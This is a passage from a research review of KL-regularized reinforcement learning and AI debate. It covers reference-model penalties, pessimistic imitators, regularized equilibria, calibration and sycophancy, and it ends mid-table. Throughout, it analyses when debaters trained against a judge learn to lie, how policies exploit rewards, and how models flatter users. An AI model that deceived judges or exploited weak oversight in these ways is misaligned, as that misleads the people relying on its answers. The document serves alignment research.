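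Much of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several blank turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continued silence adds very little divergence. The policy in the proof behaves the same way, since switching behavior adds a lot of divergence once and continuing adds little. The researchers then retrained the policies on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the divergence available per token had halved.

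OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts without being trained for the task, and usually chose the teacher that had been optimized less.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

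Nobody measured how far the silent teacher was from the human text Mixtral was trained to imitate. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from the real conversations while staying within 10 nats of the model of them. This would show the mismatch of directions occurring in practice, but the inference rests on a guess about how rare such conversations are. Web text also includes worksheets and templates that leave a blank after each speaker's name, and if these are common enough, the probability Mixtral gave to blank turns was accurate.

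### How much carries over to real models

Cohen and colleagues concede that their theory describes an unrealistic algorithm, and researchers disagree about how closely language models resemble it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues for a close resemblance. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues against the resemblance.

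The theorem requires a reference model that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations, but robotics research by Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural networks can become more certain instead. They trained networks to imitate expert movements by predicting both an action and a variance around it. Away from the demonstrations, the variance collapsed towards zero, so the networks were most confident far from their training data. A KL penalty towards such a reference model heavily penalises any departure from its guesses, even when those guesses are bad.

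This overconfidence would prevent the exploitation that the theorem describes, but only by tying the policy to baseless predictions. Rudner and colleagues treated it as a defect and replaced the networks with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their robots then learned much better. The uncertainty that makes a reference model useful in new situations is thus the same property that Cohen and colleagues say an optimizer can exploit. However, Rudner and colleagues studied continuous movements, and a language model choosing among tokens may behave differently.

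The Mixtral experiment also leaves out a step of the theory, the link between high reward and simplicity, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they did not verify. In the theorem, reward-seeking behavior incurs a small KL penalty because a short program can search for high reward. In the experiment, silence incurs a small penalty because it is repetitive, and the penalty would be just as small if silence earned nothing. They did show that an optimizer can push a language model into a simple behavior that its training data probably seldom contains, and that the behavior then sustains itself.

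Silence also differs from deception. A useful lie has to fit the question, the evidence and what the judge already knows, so it is far less repetitive than a blank line. The theorem handles this by using a program that searches for the lie, but a language model need not contain such a search in a form that a few nats could activate. The KL divergence needed to steer the model into lying depends on how readily it predicts liars, and the experiment offers no evidence on that.

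Two comments on the forum LessWrong help explain why a low divergence might still permit lies. One commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that argue for cheating. Another commenter, responding to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a post about the paper, compares the result to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. That commenter proposes checking that a text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary. A fluent lie might pass at the smaller scales and fail at the larger ones, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

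### Unprecedented events in a debate

In a debate, an unprecedented event could be any easily described condition that the honest demonstrations never included, such as the first question about a discovery made after the demonstrations ended, the first dispute over code that neither the judge nor the opponent can run, or the first debate to reach its hundredth turn. If no demonstration reached a hundredth turn, all of them fit the hypothesis that debaters are honest for 99 turns and then argue for whatever wins. The reward takes few bits to describe because it is the judge's verdict. A debater might also trigger an unprecedented event by opening with a phrase that no demonstrator used, although the phrase would add some divergence. Such events would be common because developers want debates for questions they can't check by ordinary means.

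A KL penalty with a high β can deter a switch to deception in a single short debate, as long as the reference model has no route to the same lies that adds less KL divergence. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the switch can increase the penalized reward only when it adds less than 1/β nats of divergence. At β = 0.2 that is 5 nats, or about 7 bits, which is surely too few to describe an event and a search procedure. This argument fails for an agent that collects rewards over a long series of tasks, because the possible gain grows with the length of the series while the penalty for switching stays the same.

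### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. When these hypotheses disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator queries the demonstrator, who acts instead.

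Suppose two hypotheses about the demonstrator remain. The first, with weight 0.99, predicts that the demonstrator never lies here. The second, with weight 0.01, predicts a lie 30% of the time. A Bayesian imitator averages the two and lies with probability 0.003, so a policy that always lies has a KL divergence of 5.8 nats from it. The pessimistic imitator gives the lie zero probability, so no finite KL budget permits it. It tells the truth with probability 0.7 and asks for help the other 30% of the time.

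The guarantee follows in one line. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action, and therefore

KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖demonstrator)

An agent that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the demonstrator, as safety requires. The rule changes from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The demonstrator stays among the plausible hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the correct hypothesis about the demonstrator.

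This condition is hard to meet because the correct hypothesis must be in the collection and α must be well below its prior weight w, which nobody knows. A smaller α also admits more hypotheses, which disagree more often and lead to more questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite. But their upper bound on that sum grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. With two possible actions, w at one in a thousand and α at one in ten thousand, the bound is about 5 × 10^16, which is too large to guarantee any drop in questions within a practical period.

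Their toy example went far better than that. The imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses types of restaurant for three fussy clients, and it started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of those.

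Nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator for language, and Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The guarantee also only limits the policy to what the demonstrator might do, so if the demonstrator sometimes tells convenient lies, the policy could tell them too.

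The remedy also limits what a model can achieve. A commenter on the forum post objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that people can judge results, such as a cure for malaria, even when they wouldn't have taken the steps that led to them. Cohen and colleagues accept the limit and expect "decently-superhuman" performance that isn't catastrophic. This limit matters particularly for debate, where the strongest honest argument may be one that no human demonstrator would think of.

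### Versions that could run

More recently, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that the agent can learn to perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent needs a way to measure the distance between situations so that what is right in one is nearly right in nearby ones. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. In ten dimensions, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as about T^0.95, barely slower than the linear growth expected if it never learned, and language models represent text in thousands of dimensions.

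The closest thing to a working pessimistic imitator combines several existing models and relies only on what they agree on. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) draw an answer from one of k models at random and compute the probability that each model gives it. They accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, the procedure gives no answer. With s = 1, the numerator is the lowest of the k probabilities, as in the pessimistic imitator.

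With R rounds of consensus sampling, the chance of a bad answer is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are or can recognize a bad answer. If two of three models each lie once in 10,000 answers and the third always lies, the chance of getting a lie with ten rounds is at most 1 in 1,000. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and with four rounds it always gave an answer.

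The procedure is harder to apply to long texts because two honest models rarely give similar probabilities to the same paragraph. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the procedure would almost always refuse to answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) replaces the refusal with a fallback chosen from the rejected candidates. For yes-or-no decisions, overlap only requires the models to agree on the answer, so the method suits a debater's verdict much better than its argument. The method also assumes that the safe models don't share a weakness. Models that learned from similar text may all produce the same popular falsehood, and the consensus check would then accept it.

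Other researchers apply pessimism to the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) scores each answer by the lowest estimate from several models and keeps an ordinary KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies perform better without the KL penalty when the reward model is pessimistic, whereas the penalty helps a great deal with an ordinary reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason for applying pessimism to the reward. It calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because staying near a reference model limits how far a policy can exploit a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

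## The case that honesty must come from the game

Irving and colleagues designed debate to correct the reward, and their theorem about optimal debaters involves no reference model. On this view, the rules of debate have to make honesty win. The KL penalty helps only by steadying learning and, when a game has several equilibria, by influencing which one training reaches.

The main reason to think honesty must come from the game is that a KL penalty can't add honesty that the reference model lacks. On some of the questions debate is meant for, the reference model will rarely give the true answer. The penalty then discourages the true answer just as it would discourage an unusual lie.

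However, this view requires honesty to win with the actual judge, on every kind of question, and against lies nobody has thought of yet.

### Why self-play needs steadying

Two debaters who each train against the other's latest version may never settle on fixed strategies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each player draws a number at random from a set of three, and the higher number wins. A player with the set 2, 4 and 9 beats a player with 1, 6 and 8 five times in nine. At the same rate, 1, 6 and 8 beats 3, 5 and 7, which beats 2, 4 and 9. Players who keep switching to the set that beats their opponent's current one will cycle through the three sets forever. A deceptive debater could cycle in the same way, from invented sources to faulty arithmetic and back, as the opponent's attention shifts.

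A KL penalty can stop the circling. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player improves its expected payoff subject to two penalties, one for leaving a reference policy, the "magnet", and another for moving far from its own previous policy. Without the magnet, a basic form of the algorithm cycles or diverges at any fixed step size. Adding the magnet makes each step divide a measure of the distance to equilibrium by at least 1 + ηβ, where η is the step size.

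The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls, because a smaller β also requires smaller steps. If no payoff exceeds 1 in size, the step size η can be at most β. Cutting the distance a thousandfold then takes about 700 steps at β = 0.1 and about 17,000 at β = 0.02. These figures assume that a player can adjust the probability of every action separately, which a neural network can't do, so Sokota and colleagues also trained networks on two small board games with hidden moves. They trained a fresh opponent against each policy to measure its exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to its best reply. The networks became harder to exploit as they trained with magnetic mirror descent, but not reliably with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

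### The regularized equilibrium

Let u(π_A, π_B) be the probability that Alice wins a debate when she plays policy π_A and Bob plays π_B. With a KL penalty, Alice maximizes u − β · KL(π_A‖π_ref) and Bob maximizes 1 − u − β · KL(π_B‖π_ref). A regularized equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can increase their penalized objective by changing only their own policy.

Such an equilibrium always exists in a finite game. The winning probability is linear in each player's policy and the KL divergence is convex, so each player faces a problem with a single peak, and the minimax theorem for games of this kind applies. Munos and colleagues prove that there is also only one. The proof is short:

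1. At a regularized equilibrium, each policy is the reference model tilted by the expected score against the other player. For Alice, β ln(π_A(a)/π_ref(a)) equals u(a, π_B) plus a constant, for every action a.
2. Suppose that π′_A and π′_B form another equilibrium. Subtracting its equation gives β ln(π_A(a)/π′_A(a)) = u(a, π_B) − u(a, π′_B) plus a constant.
3. Multiply both sides by π_A(a) − π′_A(a) and add over all actions. The constant disappears, and the left side becomes β · [KL(π_A‖π′_A) + KL(π′_A‖π_A)].
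4. Do the same for Bob. Since he wins exactly when Alice loses, his right side is the negative of hers.
5. Add the two equations. The right sides cancel, so β times the sum of four KL divergences is zero. None of them can be negative, so all four are zero and the two equilibria are the same.

This solution is related to the quantal response equilibrium in economics, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. The original version uses a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same name when the reference is a language model.

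Uniqueness is an advantage over unpenalized debate, in which training could end at any of several equilibria. But the uniqueness proof doesn't rely on any assumption about truth, so the single equilibrium may be honest or deceptive, depending on u and π_ref.

### What the exploitability bound guarantees

Because of the penalty, a regularized equilibrium is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, bound the difference. Let a* be Alice's best single reply to Bob's policy in the original game, and let τ be the probability that the reference model gives it. A policy that always plays a* has a divergence of ln(1/τ). At the regularized equilibrium Alice can't gain by switching to it, so

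u(a*, π_B) − β ln(1/τ) ≤ u(π_A, π_B) − β · KL(π_A‖π_ref)

Dropping the last term, which only lowers the right side, leaves

u(a*, π_B) − u(π_A, π_B) ≤ β ln(1/τ)

The left side is Alice's exploitability. Jacob and colleagues state a looser bound, using the reference model's least likely action instead of the best reply, but the steps are the same.

If the reference model plays the best reply 1% of the time, Alice gives up at most 0.46 in winning probability at β = 0.1 and 0.09 at β = 0.02. For written arguments, the bound can be applied to a whole class of replies. Applied to a single text, it is often useless, because any particular text is extremely improbable. A 300-token refutation might have a probability of e^−300, which gives a bound of 6 at β = 0.02, when no one can gain more than 1. Suppose instead that the reference model writes some sound refutation 10% of the time. A policy that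 writes only those refutations, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.1, a debater at equilibrium therefore scores at most 0.23 below what those refutations would earn on average.

A policy can have low exploitability and still be far from honest. If honesty raises the chance of winning by only 0.01, a debater who lies half the time gives up only 0.005 in winning probability. Researchers who tracked exploitability during training would see a nearly perfect player. The bound limits how much winning probability a debater loses, so it doesn't rule out frequent lies that the judge barely penalizes.

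### Honest and deceptive debaters

A small game illustrates the competing effects. Each debater chooses to be honest or deceptive. If both choose the same, each wins half the time. If they differ, the honest one wins with probability 1/2 + δ. Being honest therefore raises a debater's chance of winning by δ whatever the other does, so the game rewards honesty if δ is positive, while a negative δ means the judge favours lies.

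If the reference model deceives with probability ε, the odds of deception at the regularized equilibrium are

ε/(1 − ε) · e^(−δ/β)

The table gives the share of deceptive answers when δ is 0.2 in either direction.

| β | Honesty wins, reference deceives 1% | Honesty wins, reference deceives 30% | Lying wins, reference deceives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 26% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
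| 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 0.00005% | 0.002% | 99.6% |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage when lying wins the game, but when honesty wins, it preserves some of the reference model's dishonesty that a weaker penalty would have let the game remove. If the reference model is good, the benefit is much larger than the harm. When honesty wins, the penalty leaves a lying rate of at most 1%, which is the reference model's own rate. When lying wins, the penalty can hold the lying rate to 7% when it would otherwise be nearly 100%.

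A real judge will be good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose honesty wins by 0.2 on 19 questions in 20, and lying wins by 0.2 on the remaining one. If the reference model deceives 1% of the time, the overall rate of deception is 0.5% with a stronger penalty (β = 0.1) and 5% with a weaker one (β = 0.02), so the stronger penalty reduces deception about tenfold. If the reference model deceives 30% of the time, the rates are 9% and 5%, and the weaker penalty is better. But nearly all the lies under the weaker penalty are on questions where the judge can't catch them.

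The game treats δ as fixed, but in real training it depends on how well the debaters argue. A supporter of the game-based view can object that a strong penalty also keeps the critic near its reference, so the critic may never learn to expose lies that a better-trained one would catch, and the penalty would then contribute to the failure it is meant to prevent. Irving and colleagues worried that two honest debaters might forget how to catch lies, but at β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, a debater with the better reference model still deceives about once in 730 answers, which might give its opponent some practice. Only experiments with trained debaters can show which effect matters more.

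### Regularized games with language models

Munos and colleagues developed their theory for training on human preferences. Their judge compares two answers and estimates how likely a person is to prefer one to the other, rather than scoring each answer separately. The goal is a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, to those of any rival policy. They add a KL penalty partly because developers may want the trained policy to stay close to one they know to be safe.

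Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. After T steps, the policy's KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 nats after 80,000 steps at β = 0.1, or two million at β = 0.02. A similar method that trains the policy against its own latest version also converges. But Munos and colleagues note that its speed depends on the smallest probability the reference model assigns to any answer, which is tiny for a language model.

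The researchers tried several versions of the method on a task of summarizing online posts and had a large model, PaLM 2, compare the results. A policy trained only to beat the reference model did so 94% of the time, but lost to one trained by pure self-play in 79% of comparisons. The best results came from training against a mixture of mostly the current policy and some of the reference model. PaLM 2 preferred the summaries from one such version to those from pure self-play 59% of the time. The researchers present this as an illustration of the method rather than a careful comparison of methods. They also measured preference rather than truth, and if people prefer flattering falsehoods, the equilibrium of the preference game will contain them.

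More recent work gives stronger evidence that a penalty helps self-play. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty towards the reference model to an existing self-play method that had none. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model compares answers to instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the smaller Gemma-2B, it rose only from 50.5% to 51.8%. For Mistral, a mixture of both directions of KL divergence worked best. Tang and colleagues also report better ratings for truthfulness and honesty, but those ratings came from a reward model, so a policy that had learned to fool such models could earn them too.

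They attribute the gain to the weakness of the judge, which had only 0.4 billion parameters. Without a penalty, the policy could drift to answers that the judge assessed inaccurately. So in these runs the penalty both stabilized learning and protected the policy from judge error. This explanation doesn't fit well with a strict version of the game-based view, in which the penalty has no protective role.

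The theory extends to multi-turn games such as debate. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves convergence to the regularized equilibrium when the judge compares whole conversations. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies players who learn from a fixed record of n past games. With the penalty, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas the usual guarantee without it is 1/√n. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred.

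Their theorem requires data on what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is honest, the data must include debates in which one player lies and the other is honest, so purely honest debates wouldn't be enough.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the penalty makes explicit caution unnecessary, because an action that the reference model almost never takes keeps a negligible probability however high its estimated value. This is true if the action has zero probability under the reference model, but otherwise it depends on β. At β = 0.05, the odds bound allows a lie that the reference model tells one time in a million to become almost certain.

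### Shrinking the penalty and moving the reference

If the game makes honesty win, the penalty leaves lies that the game would have removed. Game theorists have the same problem with ordinary games, where they want the true equilibrium and use the penalty only to reach it. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet that favours no action ends with exploitability above zero.

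One solution is to reduce β during training. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does this for players who see only their own results. It rewards randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives every action equal probability. When each player makes only one decision per game, the gap to equilibrium is guaranteed to shrink roughly as t^(−1/8) after t rounds. At that rate, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds, so the guarantee is of little practical use, although training may converge faster.

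The other solution is to keep β fixed and move the reference. Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains the players until they settle at the regularized equilibrium, makes that equilibrium the new reference, and repeats. The successive equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) supplies theory for such methods. It shows how to recover the original equilibrium when it is interior, meaning that the players use every action with some probability, so an equilibrium in which nobody ever lies is not interior.

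Sokota and colleagues tried both solutions with magnetic mirror descent on small poker and dice games. Both approached the true equilibrium about as fast as, or faster than, counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving poker. Researchers disagree about how much theory supports these methods. *NashDreamer* states that there are no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet or a shrinking penalty. But *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) treats convergence as established for regularized methods of this kind.

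Moving the reference undoes the protection that an honest reference was supposed to give. In the game of honest and deceptive debaters, each round of training multiplies the odds of deception by e^(−δ/β). If the new policy then becomes the reference, the next round multiplies them by the same factor again. After k rounds the odds are

ε/(1 − ε) · e^(−kδ/β)

which is exactly what a single round with a penalty of β/k would give. With β = 0.1, δ = −0.2 and an original reference model that deceives 1% of the time, deception reaches 6.9% after one round, 36% after two and 99.6% after five. The first round uses only 0.08 nats per debater, and a developer who checked each round against its own reference would see a modest change. To notice the trend, the developer would have to keep measuring divergence from the original model.

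Moving the reference helps when honesty wins the game. If the reference model starts out deceiving 30% of the time, its deception rate falls to 5.5% after one round and 0.8% after two. Developers should therefore let the reference move if they trust the game and keep it fixed if they trust the original model.

A result from Kubicek and colleagues combines the two kinds of trust. Suppose G is the total of what each debater could gain by deviating from the reference policy while the other follows it. They prove that, with a fixed reference, the two debaters' divergences at the regularized equilibrium add up to at most G/β, because a debater deviates only if the gain covers the penalty, and G limits the gains available. If the rules make an honest reference policy so hard to beat that G is 0.001, then at β = 0.1 the divergences total at most 0.01 nats. If one debater accounted for all of that,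 its rate of lying could rise from one in 10,000 answers to about 0.4%.

The guarantee therefore needs both a good game, to make G small, and a fixed penalty, to keep movement small when G is small. When lying wins by 0.2, G is about 0.4 even with a nearly honest reference model. At β = 0.1, the limit on movement is then 4 nats, which is far too loose to rule out frequent lying.

### Which equilibrium survives

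Reducing β to zero has one lasting effect on a game with several equilibria. Among all of them, it selects the one closest to the reference model. To see why, take any equilibrium of the original game, with policies σ_A and σ_B, and compare it with the regularized equilibrium, π_A and π_B. At the regularized equilibrium, Alice doesn't gain by switching to σ_A, and Bob doesn't gain by switching to σ_B. Adding those two statements gives

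u(σ_A, π_B) − u(π_A, σ_B) ≤ β · [D(σ) − D(π)]

where D is the sum of both players' KL divergences from their references. The left side can't be negative, because an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. So D(π) is never larger than D(σ), whatever the value of β.

As β approaches zero, the exploitability bound forces the regularized equilibrium towards an equilibrium of the original game. This limit is the original equilibrium with the smallest total KL divergence from the reference model. It is unique because the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex.

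The KL penalty helps honesty when the judge is indifferent (δ = 0). Every mixture of honesty and deception is then an equilibrium, and training without a penalty could drift to any of them. With the penalty, the debaters keep the reference model's 1% rate of deception at every β, including in the limit.

But the selection works only among exact ties. If lying wins by just 0.001, deception is the only equilibrium, and the debater always lies in the limit as β approaches zero. At a realistic β, the result is still much like that of an exact tie. The rate of deception is 1.1% at β = 0.01, and it passes 99% only when β falls to about 0.0001. Developers who want the reference model to settle close cases should therefore keep β well above zero.

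The proof that there is only one regularized equilibrium fails for most prover–verifier games, because the prover's gain is not always the verifier's loss, so the two right sides no longer cancel. The useless equilibrium that Anil and colleagues found, in which the verifier ignores the prover, may therefore exist alongside a good one. A strong penalty on both players can ensure there is only one regularized equilibrium. If each player's payoff lies between 0 and 1, the same argument with Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, shows that a β above 0.5 is enough. But at β = 0.5 the odds between two actions can change by a factor of at most 7.4, which leaves little room to learn. With a weaker penalty, there may be several equilibria, and the one that training reaches can depend on where it starts.

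### Human conventions in Diplomacy

The clearest evidence that a penalty can select a good equilibrium comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need allies to win. In the version researchers used, players send no messages and signal their intentions only through their moves. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself, because it had learned ways of cooperating that no other players shared.

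Jacob and colleagues built piKL, which plans each move with a penalty towards a model trained to imitate people. For every player, the agent considers up to 30 moves that the imitation model finds likely. It then simulates the players' choices many times, shifting the imitation model's probabilities towards moves that have done well so far, and plays the average of the resulting policies. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With a milder penalty of β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better. In games against a mixed pool of agents, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for an unpenalized search and 7.9% for the imitation model.

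Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended the method to training. They replaced the single β with a range of values, so the agent could expect others to play like humans while being freer to depart from human play itself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, had the two highest average scores among players with more than two games. They also found that when self-play started from the imitation model but had no continuing penalty, the policy still moved away from human conventions.

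For debate, the most relevant convention is language. Bakhtin and colleagues remark that agents who learned to communicate entirely by self-play would almost certainly not invent English. Debaters need a judge to understand them, and a penalty towards a model of human text helps preserve the ordinary meanings of their words. Honesty differs from such conventions because a debater can gain by breaking it. An agent in Diplomacy benefits when its allies can predict it, so the game itself rewards staying close to human play. A debater who has found a lie the judge believes gets no such reward for staying honest.

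## Whether the reference model is honest

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model whether or not that model is honest. Defenders of the penalty therefore need to know how often the reference model gives dishonest answers, and most of the usual tests do not measure this.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A model is accurate if its answers are true. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it holds with 70% confidence are true. It is honest if it asserts what its own information supports. A model that learned from a faulty textbook is honest but inaccurate when it repeats the textbook's errors. A debater that has the right answer but argues for a wrong one is dishonest.

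Pretrained models, also called base models, have only learned to predict how texts continue. Given the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet, a base model should continue the pamphlet rather than correct it, because a correction is a less likely continuation. The model makes no assertions of its own, so we can call it honest only in the strained sense that its probabilities reflect what it has learned about text.

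Pretraining does encourage calibration, for a reason that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set out in a short derivation. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let p(A) be the share of training text that falls in A, and q(A) the share of the model's own writing that does. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s and rescale. The training loss becomes

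L(s) = L(1) − p(A) · ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) · q(A))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A). If the two shares differ, a small change in s would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that change should have learned to during training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this calibration extends to the meanings of answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

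Calibration isn't enough to make a good reference model, though. A calibrated model that is 70% confident in one answer writes a different answer the other 30% of the time, without marking it as a guess. Having the correct answer as the most likely one doesn't solve this, because the penalty uses the whole distribution. If all the other answers are false, the odds bound at β = 0.2 allows the policy to give a false one up to 98% of the time.

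Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it can't work out from anything else. The minimum rate is roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic or to facts that appear often, but the rare facts it does apply to are also the ones a judge is least likely to know.

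### What later training does to calibration

Base models also learn falsehoods that people repeat. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give plausible misinformation. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues recount in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that larger models did worse at first because they had picked up more misconceptions, but that even larger models reversed the trend. Later training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which is one reason to prefer a later model as the reference.

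The main reason to prefer an earlier version of the model is that it is better calibrated. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared the base and final versions of seven Gemma and Qwen models on a multiple-choice exam. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the final ones. For the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 49.4% to 47.8%.

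Reinforcement learning and preference training seem to harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on identical data in different ways and found good calibration after supervised training but worse after DPO or reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models trained with GRPO gain more accuracy but stay overconfident.

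Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed one model, Tülu 3, through every stage of training. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These made up 0.28% of answers for the base model, 1.16% after supervised training, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after a final stage with automatically checked rewards. The exact figures may be unreliable, since the paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 such errors for the same base model, but the increase is much larger than these discrepancies.

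A confident error in the reference model is worse than a hesitant one because the KL penalty for correcting it is larger. If the reference model gives the true answer 20% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the reference model. At 1%, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

These findings favour a base or supervised model over a finished chat model. But Nakkiran and colleagues' theory requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Debaters also argue at length, so a base model's good calibration on short answers may not carry over to debates.

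### Sycophancy at each stage

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the evidence, is a closer parallel to what could go wrong in debate, because a debater also addresses someone whose approval matters. Researchers have usually blamed it on training with human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer when a user argued against it, and how often they sided with a user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral).

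| Test | Model | Base | Supervised | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
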